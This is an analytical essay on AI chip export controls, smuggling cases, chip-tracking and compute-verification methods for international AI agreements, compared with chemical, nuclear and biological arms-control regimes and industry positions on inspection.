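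Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lobbied President Trump in person. In July 2025, soon after the two met, the administration reversed its three-month-old block on the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the conditions for those sales in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Officials rely on the exporter for the American figure, though they can check it. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no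 more powerful than the exporter says. The laboratory chooses the samples itself and may have no financial interest in any party to the sale.

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could often rent them. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes concern that China was accessing advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. The main American restrictions are now as follows.

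| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to China | Licence, considered case by case under the conditions above |
| More powerful chips to China | Licence, which officials normally refuse |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in a third country | Licence, which officials normally refuse |
| Advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence, unless the customer is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale |
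| Chips for a data centre abroad that rents a large amount of computing to Chinese-owned companies | Licence, considered case by case |

The last restriction also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so the limit is 750 such chips. At a realistic efficiency of 40 percent, they would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's AI law starts to apply.

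The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, but a Chinese company could still try to rent 750 chips from each of 14 unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model across all of them, but it could use them for work that divides easily, such as having a model attempt thousands of practice problems. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so someone has to check that a customer who rents chips for recommendations uses them only for that.

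The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who ultimately owns their customers. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after it has received its chips also needs a licence, and those already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The firm that rents out a chip therefore now shares the seller's job of screening customers, for as long as the chip is useful.

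### What is known about smuggling

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but gave no estimate of how many (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little outsiders know. Legal sales may well be larger, since US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

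The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that some of these chips may have gone to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. That June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation but has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

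In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is partly true, as it was for the German exporters of the 1980s. But Nvidia knew how many chips Megaspeed was ordering and could ask whether Megaspeed had enough buildings and electricity to run them. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Huang also had not disclosed a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Whatever the investigation finds, a gatekeeper's judgement should not depend on a sales relationship like that one.

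### Checking where a chip is

A location check could show whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres, since the signal has to make a round trip. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster.

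The method can't tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, and a thief who extracted the secret key could answer from anywhere nearby. A smuggler might also disconnect the chip, and the missing response would show that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone. A location check also can't stop someone in Shanghai from remotely using a chip in Singapore.

The company would reveal a chip's identity and rough location, but nothing about what the chip computes. Customers may not believe this. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for chips to be tracked, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Such suspicion could lose Nvidia sales, since a customer who fears American control of a chip might buy a Chinese one.

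Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chip tracking, since May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored it, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The only evidence is Foster's account, since nothing was in writing and Nvidia did not comment. If it is accurate, the association was using technical doubts to oppose a measure that its most important member thought was feasible.

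The bill would let the Commerce Department choose between signals from the chip, inspections and other methods. Rehman, a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspections need only be "periodic", which would give a cheat time to prepare. The objection is sound, because an owner who had sold some chips could borrow others for the day of the visit, unless the inspectors checked serial numbers. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want to add to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

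Nvidia has started to do some of this itself. On 30 November it announced that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also said that it supported a law to back up the new remote access rule. These are real changes, but they came three days before its chief executive had to appear before the Senate, and Nvidia can drop the requirement because it is the company's own.

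### How much computing did they do?

Suppose that two governments agree that nobody will use more than 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model. A company declares that it has trained one on 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the company reports a utilisation of 40 percent. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the total is:

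10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

The declared run is comfortably within the limit. The table shows what happens if part of the declaration is false.

| What really happened | Chips | Utilisation | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 10,000 | 40% | 100 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| The chips worked harder | 10,000 | 60% | 100 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| The company hid 5,000 chips | 15,000 | 40% | 100 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
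| The run lasted longer | 10,000 | 40% | 150 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Harder work and hidden chips | 15,000 | 60% | 100 | 7.8 × 10^25 |

Any one of these lies is enough to break the limit, but some are harder for inspectors to detect than others. If the 5,000 hidden chips were in the same building, they would add about 7 megawatts to its electricity use, which a meter would show, but the meter would not detect chips kept elsewhere. False utilisation figures are harder to catch with a meter, because a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of power.

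Even so, a company can exaggerate its inefficiency only so far, because utilisation can never exceed 100 percent. In 100 days, 10,000 chips can perform at most 8.6 × 10^25 operations. The governments could avoid utilisation figures altogether by limiting chips and days instead. At 100 percent utilisation, 10,000 chips would reach 5 × 10^25 operations in 58 days. Such a rule would be much easier to check but would penalise honest companies, which never get close to 100 percent.

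The agreement would also have to define an operation. Many chips work about twice as fast with eight-bit numbers as with sixteen-bit ones, so a company could roughly double its real total by using eight-bit numbers while reporting the sixteen-bit speed.

### Four ways to verify an agreement

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied how governments had checked compliance with nuclear agreements and whether they could do the same for large-scale AI training. The strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, but weaker early versions had missed secret facilities. Baker concluded that the main foreseeable problems with checking AI chips, such as secrecy and cost, could become about as manageable as the problems governments had solved for nuclear weapons. To prepare, researchers would have to develop secure ways to inspect chips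 without exposing their users' data, and governments would have to build a limited system that they could expand quickly.

Baker's conclusion is more optimistic than Fujimoto and Benz's, but the two papers are mostly about different questions. Baker asks whether inspectors can check the use of physical hardware, while Fujimoto and Benz ask whether anyone can measure the danger of a model. One weakness in the case for optimism is that governments solved their nuclear problems one at a time over several decades, and for an AI agreement they might have to solve all of them in a few years.

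Later work has mostly added detail. In 2024 Wasil, Reed and colleagues compared ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Some, such as satellite images and monitoring of energy use, need little cooperation from the suspected country, while others need its permission or special features in its chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of checks, so that if one failed, another might still catch a cheat. The layers include security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They warned that much of the technology did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested.

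#### Chip registers

A register would list every advanced chip, its owner and its location. Makers would report what they sold, owners would report what they held, and inspectors would compare the two, much as they compare a nuclear plant's receipts with its stock. The register would have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose makers have delivered a million chips to a country, and its companies declare 940,000 and prove they scrapped another 20,000. The missing 40,000 are only 4 percent of the total, but at 40 percent utilisation they could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, nearly three times the limit in the example.

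A chip maker would have to reveal its customers, and a chip owner would have to reveal how much computing power it had, which its competitors would want to know. The owner could limit this by listing its chips privately and giving inspectors only a short code for each entry, computed from the chip's serial number, its location and a secret random number. The inspectors couldn't work out the entry from the code, but they could detect a later change to the entry because it would no longer match the code. They would choose some entries at random, and the owner would reveal only those. They would still learn roughly how many chips there were, unless the owner added dummy entries, which would make the list harder to check.

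A register would also have to include Chinese manufacturers. China is building its own AI chip industry, and Nvidia's sales records would not cover those chips.

#### Data-centre inspections

Inspectors would visit data centres to check whether the declared chips were there and whether anyone had tampered with them. If a company declares 10,000 chips but 100 are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The company would have to reveal the site's location and some of its layout, and the inspectors might learn how it connects and cools its machines. Managed access could limit what they learn. For example, staff could bring the selected machines to a separate room.

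Baker points out that nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. But visits to declared sites would not find an undeclared one. A large site might show up in satellite images or electricity records, but 1,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse would use only about 1.4 megawatts, so intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would probably have to find them.

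#### Records of training runs

Inspectors would need records to find out what the chips had been doing. Yonadav Shavit, whose work Baker builds on, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The company would also keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would then take snapshots from a random selection of chips, rerun short parts of the training, and check that the recorded training produced those snapshots.

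If a company secretly trained a forbidden model on 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who took snapshots from 30 random chips during the training would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 1,000. That chip's snapshot would not match any declared run. This would also help inspectors detect false utilisation figures, because the record shows how much work the chips actually did.

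The company would have to reveal much more than under a register, including its training data, its code and the model itself, at least to a machine. Handing these to foreign inspectors would be reckless. The two sides could instead build a small computer centre that both had examined, disconnect it from the outside world and rerun the samples there. The inspectors would receive only a yes or no for each sample, and both sides would watch the storage drives being destroyed. Building computers that two rival governments both trust is difficult. Small rounding differences may also keep an honest rerun from matching exactly, so the test needs a tolerance, which a cheat might exploit.

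#### Outside evaluation

Limits on computing provide little information about whether a particular model is dangerous, so an agreement could require outside experts to test models before release or at agreed points in training. A foreign government would probably not trust the auditors that American companies choose under the White House accord.

The company would have to let the evaluators query its model, probably with some of its safeguards switched off. As with resident evaluators, it could keep the model on its own computers and withhold the code and training data. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights would help prove that the model it released was the one the evaluators had tested. But companies often update their models, and each update changes the fingerprint, so the agreement would have to specify which changes required a new test.

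Test results could be as sensitive as the model. A Chinese evaluator who tested whether an American model could break into computer networks might learn how to break into them, as might an American testing a Chinese model. The two governments could agree on a set of tests and share only the scores, but then each would have to trust the other's scores. Joint teams could watch the tests without taking notes away. This might work for biology questions with known answers, but less well for cyberattacks, where the model's method is the secret.

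### What employees and governments want

On 28 July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The request fits Baker's advice to prepare methods before governments need them. Employees of AI companies also have useful knowledge, since an engineer who runs a training cluster knows where someone could hide a run or falsify a record. The chemical companies sent that kind of expert to Geneva, but the effort the AI employees asked for had not yet begun.

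The US government's public position has been less welcoming. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, although Trump had offered the General Assembly an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons the day before. The Commerce Department says the November chip rule is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips.

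China has spoken more favourably about international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. China did not say in either proposal whether foreign inspectors could enter its data centres. Beijing has called the American chip controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes, and would probably raise them in any negotiation. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement provided no way to check this.

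Export controls and an agreement would also undermine each other. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips could not enter them in a register without admitting how it got them, so it would have a strong reason to hide the chips that inspectors most wanted to find. The United States could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. That would make the register more accurate but reward the smugglers' customers and encourage others to buy smuggled chips before the deadline.

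## Why industry's part differed between the regimes

The four cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who owned the technology | Companies' roles | What an inspector would see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Mostly private firms | Inspected party, gatekeeper and rule-shaper | Tanks, pipes, accounts and sometimes samples, which reveal little about how a firm makes its product | Ban in force since 1997, with routine inspections |
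| Nuclear | Governments at first, then a mix of state and private firms | Inspected party and gatekeeper, with influence mostly through their own governments | Material accounts and agreed measuring points | Treaty in force since 1970, with inspections required only in countries without nuclear weapons |
| Biological | Mostly private firms and universities | Gatekeeper and rule-shaper, but never under routine international inspection | Living strains, which can be a firm's most valuable secret | Ban in force since 1975, without inspectors; the United States rejected a protocol in 2001 |
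| AI | A few private firms | Gatekeeper and rule-shaper, with outside checks just beginning | Models, training records and chips | No treaty; voluntary promises and some regional laws |

What companies wanted and what governments agreed to need separate explanations, because the two could differ. In 1991, chemical companies asked for wider inspections than their own government would accept. A correct explanation of the companies' position may therefore not explain the treaty's terms.

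### Detection and disclosure

*Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 paper by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, proposes that two properties of the technology explain much of the difference. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone can't explain why arms control succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the military version looks different, whether making it takes different equipment and methods, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. A battleship is easy to identify by its guns and armour, but a factory's purpose is often harder to tell. The online appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes how Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War had to separate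 general-use machines from those for making weapons. Germany had about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods, and one firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery disguised as railway work.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be higher for technologies that are cheap and have many uses. Vaynman and Volpe score the military and civilian sides separately, since a technology can be common in only one of them.

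Low distinguishability creates a detection problem, because inspectors have to look closely to catch a violation. If the technology is also highly integrated, looking closely reveals things unrelated to the treaty, which creates a disclosure problem. Suppose two countries ban armed drones but allow civilian ones. The two kinds look alike, so inspectors would have to visit ordinary drone factories. There they might learn how a company builds its power systems and how many military drones the country could make in a war. The host government would most want to refuse the very access that inspectors need to do their job.

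Combining the two properties gives four situations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Modest prospects; governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects; intrusive inspections are necessary but tolerable (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone"; inspectors need to see more than governments will show them (cyber weapons, modern drones) |

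Vaynman and Volpe checked these predictions against 24 technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. The most persuasive cases are technologies that changed position. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well as missile sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better spy satellites also helped, but American intelligence analysts writing in 1971 emphasised the differences between missiles and space rockets.

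Space technology moved the other way. In the 1970s satellites became useful to ordinary military units and to business. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

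### How well the cases fit

Nuclear technology fits the theory well. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 officials in Bonn worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to spy on West Germany's nuclear industry, but they did not mention any wider danger to the country's security.

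The details fit the theory less well. The 1971 model agreement limited inspectors to agreed points and gave them only the minimum of information. Under the theory, such restrictions are typical of highly integrated technologies such as aircraft. Evidently, a small, isolated industry can also have secrets that its government will bargain hard to protect.

Chemical and biological technology are harder to explain, because Vaynman and Volpe give them identical scores for the period after 1953: hard to distinguish, low military integration, high civilian integration. On those scores alone, the two should have had similar treaties. To explain the difference, they ask whether military or commercial concerns weighed more heavily in each negotiation. The military saw few risks in chemical inspections, and the chemical industry's worries proved manageable because governments already regulated it closely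 and its technology was mature. Biotechnology companies had newer secrets and fought harder to keep them. Chemical technology therefore belongs with nuclear technology in the table above, and biological technology in the dead zone.

This is a sensible reading of the history, but it separates the two cases by the age and value of the secrets, which are not among the theory's two dimensions. Vaynman and Volpe also decided which concern mattered more by looking at negotiations whose results they already knew, so the chemical and biological cases illustrate the theory more than they test it.

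Their scoring of biodefence is also a problem. They count the growing military use of biotechnology, including defensive research, on the civilian side, although the Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence projects to protect. If this work counted as military, biological technology would score high on both the military and civilian sides and fall in the dead zone even if drug companies had said nothing. Their claim that government officials persuaded the chemical industry to accept intrusive monitoring is also hard to reconcile with the industry's 1991 proposal.

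The Biological Weapons Convention also fits the theory poorly, because the theory predicts that agreements in the dead zone are nearly impossible. Vaynman and Volpe rate this case as only moderate support. They point out that the treaty left out verification, and that the United States had already given up its biological weapons and saw little reason for the Soviets to cheat.

#### AI in the dead zone

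Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign that a system has a military purpose is likely to be buried in its code. An inspector with access to that code could learn about many other weapons and products, because armed forces and companies will use AI for so many purposes.

That argument is strong against a ban on military AI, but weaker against a limit on the computing used to train a model. Such a limit would apply to both a hospital's model and an army's, so inspectors would only have to count chips, not tell the two models apart. The disclosure problem would remain, because those chips would be running many companies' private work. The appendix scores semiconductors as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but leaves them out of the test because a chip alone is not a weapon and governments had shown little interest in limiting such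 components by treaty.

Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They think that a total ban on military AI is unworkable but that governments might restrict some uses. To verify compliance, inspectors could examine systems closely, check features visible from outside, or monitor computing hardware. Vaynman and Volpe also see more promise in rules about behaviour than in limits on what a country may own. They acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That delay might be tolerable for a minor cyberattack, but much less so for an engineered epidemic.

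### Five rival explanations

Harris emphasises that governments developed nuclear technology for weapons, whereas biological and information technology were civilian first. Even in 2016, only 15 countries had enrichment or reprocessing plants, and fewer than ten supplied reactors or the technology for such plants. Governments could therefore settle most nuclear questions among themselves, and companies had to work through governments. This is the best explanation for the nuclear industry's quiet role, but it does not explain why chemical and drug companies behaved so differently from each other, since both industries were old and civilian.

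The value of the secrets explains that comparison better. In a July 1998 position paper, quoted in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, PhRMA listed "the potential loss of proprietary information" as the first risk. A new drug took 10 to 12 years to develop in the 1990s and cost about $360 million.

But nuclear firms had valuable secrets too, including centrifuge designs, and still came under inspection. The difference is better explained by whether inspectors can check compliance without access to those secrets. Nuclear and chemical inspectors usually can, by measuring material at agreed points or testing for traces of nerve agent. In a drug plant, the living strain may be both the company's main secret and the inspectors' best evidence. The same is often true of an AI model.

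Even this explanation is incomplete. Klotz and colleagues agreed on a plan that would have let a plant's managers decide what inspectors saw, but PhRMA still opposed visits that did not follow an accusation.

The difference was partly due to reputation. Chemical companies had a bad name after Agent Orange and could improve it by supporting a popular ban. Drug companies made medicines, so they had little to gain from a visit by weapons inspectors, and they had seen from the Russian visit to Pfizer that one could harm them. Reputation can explain almost any decision after the fact, so the explanation is most convincing where the timing supports it, as in the chemical association's first endorsement of a ban, soon after the Vietnam War.

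The 2007 conference paper *The Relationship Between Scientists, Industry and US Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* suggests that companies occasionally pursue "more enlightened ends" than profit. Some of the executives probably did, but a company also has good financial reasons to repair its image, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits.

The dates when each industry took a position don't support early organisation as an explanation. The chemical manufacturers' association was much older, dating from 1872, while the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO) was only a few years old when the protocol talks got going. But the chemical association's board adopted its policy in October 1987 and PhRMA adopted its position in May 1996, each about five years before the chemical treaty opened for signature and the United States rejected the protocol, respectively. If anything, PhRMA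 was early, since it had a position more than a year before the negotiators had a consolidated draft, whereas the chemical talks were already well advanced by 1987.

PhRMA had no clear government position to discuss. American diplomats had worked with chemical companies early, but Tucker describes a biological weapons delegation that had no agreed instructions for three years and could not even circulate substantive policy papers. In 2004 CSIS still thought that drug and biotechnology firms could match the chemical industry by playing an "equally admired" role. But industry support may also have led to closer contact with diplomats, who naturally spend more time with an industry that wants a treaty.

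Governments' wish to protect their own secrets explains the outcomes of the treaty negotiations better than it explains the companies' positions. It accounts for the narrowing of the 1991 chemical proposal and for much of the American opposition to the biological protocol. The five nuclear powers also kept their weapons plants out of the nuclear inspection system altogether. This doesn't explain why PhRMA disliked random visits, but it suggests that the visits would have faced government opposition whatever PhRMA thought.

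Governments also had reasons to let the protocol fail. In 2001, before the United States formally rejected it, an Arms Control Association article attributed the expected decision to an administration with "a demonstrated antipathy to arms treaties". The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* adds that hard-line countries in the Non-Aligned Movement were no keener on a protocol than the United States seemed to be.

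There were so many opponents that it is hard to put much of the blame on the drug companies. The 2007 paper also found that their industry played a minor role in the American decision, while the chemical industry made a "tremendous contribution" to the chemical treaty's success. Both findings can be true, because an industry can greatly help a government that wants a treaty to make it work, but a government that does not want one can reject it whether or not the industry objects.

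The military value of the weapons also matters. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable, which is why governments have banned chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. This helps to explain why governments wanted a strict chemical treaty, but it explains less about biological weapons, which the United States also considered nearly useless in 1972.

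### One association, two positions

PhRMA's positions on the two agreements are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. A White House fact sheet, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, lists PhRMA, with more than 100 member companies, and BIO, with more than 650 members, among the supporters of ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. PhRMA had adopted its position on the biological protocol eleven months before the Senate voted on the chemical treaty, so it was supporting routine international inspections under the chemical treaty while opposing them under the biological protocol.

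PhRMA was therefore not against arms control in general, and it did not object in principle to foreign inspectors in American factories. The industry held both positions at once, under the same president, so a change of mind between the two treaties does not explain the difference either.

The value of biological secrets may not fully explain the difference, because the two treaties also differed in other ways, most importantly in who would have to receive inspectors. According to the fact sheet, a large proportion of the about 140 American companies likely to face routine chemical inspections belonged to the chemical manufacturers' association. PhRMA's members could support the chemical treaty knowing that inspectors would mostly visit other companies, but they would have been among the main companies inspected under the biological protocol.

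The chemical treaty was also finished and already included protections for companies. The biological weapons protocol was still a draft, so opposing random visits in 1996 may have been partly a bargaining position. Rejecting the chemical treaty would have put American chemical trade at risk, while the protocol's opponents faced no comparable penalty.

A current dispute in The Hague could help distinguish between these explanations. If the members of the chemical treaty lower the thresholds for very potent drug ingredients, many more drug plants will become eligible for inspection, under rules that have protected chemical firms for almost thirty years. These plants use ordinary chemistry, so living strains would not be at risk. If drug companies accept the change, that would suggest biological secrets were the main obstacle in the 1990s. If they fight it, they probably gave their support in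 1997 in large part because other companies would host the inspectors.

### Too many causes, too few cases

A sceptic could object that three or four cases can't separate five rival explanations. If each explanation is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and we have results for only three because the AI case is still unresolved. Several causes also occurred together. Drug companies, for example, had valuable secrets, a good reputation to lose and a government with secrets of its own, so their opposition to visits fits all three explanations.

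The objection is right about comparisons between whole cases. A table like the one at the top of this section can suggest causes but can't show which of them explain the differences. Vaynman and Volpe's study of 29 cases gives better evidence about the two properties it examines, but it doesn't record what companies wanted in each case.

Evidence from within a single case can be better for telling the explanations apart, because they sometimes predict different events. In 1991 the chemical industry and the American military wanted different things, and the military got its way. In January 1998 the American government proposed that a simple majority could approve a challenge investigation, although PhRMA wanted a three-quarters majority. Britain supported random visits even though it had large drug companies. These episodes count against the idea that companies decided the outcome, even if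 many other causes were present.

Much of this evidence comes from companies' own statements, and a company that feared losing money might well have preferred to cite the risk of stolen secrets. The evidence is also mostly American, and we know much less about what Soviet, Chinese or Indian firms wanted, or whether anyone consulted them.

### What the explanations predict for AI developers

The test supports each proposed cause at least in part, except early organisation, which it does not support as a separate cause. Comparing PhRMA's two positions adds another cause, which is who bears the burden of inspection.

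| Explanation | Prediction for AI | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Private origin | Developers will negotiate for themselves and supply much of the expertise | Government secrets |
| Secrets that are also the evidence | Developers will accept reports and supervised tests, but resist giving outsiders their models, code or training data | Reputation |
| Reputation | Developers will invite visible checks after embarrassing incidents | Secrets |
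| Burden | Each company will favour rules that fall mainly on other firms | Reputation |
| Government secrets | Governments will exempt military AI, even if developers want wider checks | Private origin |
| Detection and disclosure | Governments will fail to agree on verified limits for military AI | Nothing directly, though limits on training may avoid part of the problem |

The conflict between secrets and reputation is already visible among AI developers. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators nearly the access an employee has, which fits the reputation explanation much better than the secrecy explanation. The White House accord of 2026 fits both, because auditors the companies hire themselves look good to the public and pose little danger to trade secrets. A better test would be whether developers let evaluators they did not choose and cannot dismiss work with unreleased models. If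 they do, concern about secrets is weaker than the drug industry's history suggests. The test would be harder still if the evaluators came from a rival country.

Early evidence from chip makers suggests that a company's support for inspection depends partly on who bears the burden. Nvidia has supported a law on remote access to chips, which would mostly burden data centres, while its trade association opposed a bill to require tracking of the chips themselves. PhRMA similarly distinguished inspections of other people's plants from inspections of its own members' plants. But Nvidia has also built a location tool and begun to require some customers to use it, which suggests that it does not only want to pass the work to others. Concern for its reputation may have contributed, as its chief executive was about to testify in the Senate.

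AI's private origin and the government secrets tied to it lead to opposite predictions about whether developers or governments will have the final say. AI developers know far more about their models than any ministry does, so they should have at least as much influence as the chemical companies had in Geneva. But the more the armed forces rely on the same models and data centres, the more military secrets an inspection of a private company could reveal. Developers might then ask for international checks and find their own government opposed, as the chemical industry did in 1991, when the government prevailed.
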